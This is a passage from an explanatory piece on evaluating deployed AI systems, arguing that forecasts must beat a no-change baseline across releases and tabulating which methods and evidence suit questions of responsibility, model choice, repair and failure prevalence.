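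One accurate forecast could still be luck, especially if the rate had hardly changed from the previous model. The supplier should repeat the forecast over several releases and check whether it is more accurate than assuming no change. OpenAI's deployment simulation was not more accurate than that baseline overall. A test that passed this check would have evidence of predictive validity, which most benchmarks lack, and engineers would also know why it works.

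### Matching the evidence to the question

Waymo's low rate of injury crashes helps someone choose between a robotaxi and a human driver, but engineers trying to keep its cars out of closed lanes need to trace how cars ended up in them. Other decisions about deployed systems similarly depend on either overall rates or investigations of individual cases.

| Question | Method | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
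| Who is responsible for this failure? | Case analysis, with replays to estimate the probability of necessity | Saved records, the exact model version, and who had agreed to control each part of the system |
| Which model should we choose? | Comparison of failure rates on the buyer's own kind of work, with random assignment if possible | Failures and sessions for each model, or a benchmark whose forecasts have matched such rates |
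| What should we repair? | Case analysis to find a possible repair, then an experiment | Replays with the repair in place, then failure rates in use with and without it |
| How common is the failure? | Counting in a random sample of uses | A fixed definition, the number of uses, and checks that also cover uses nobody complained about |
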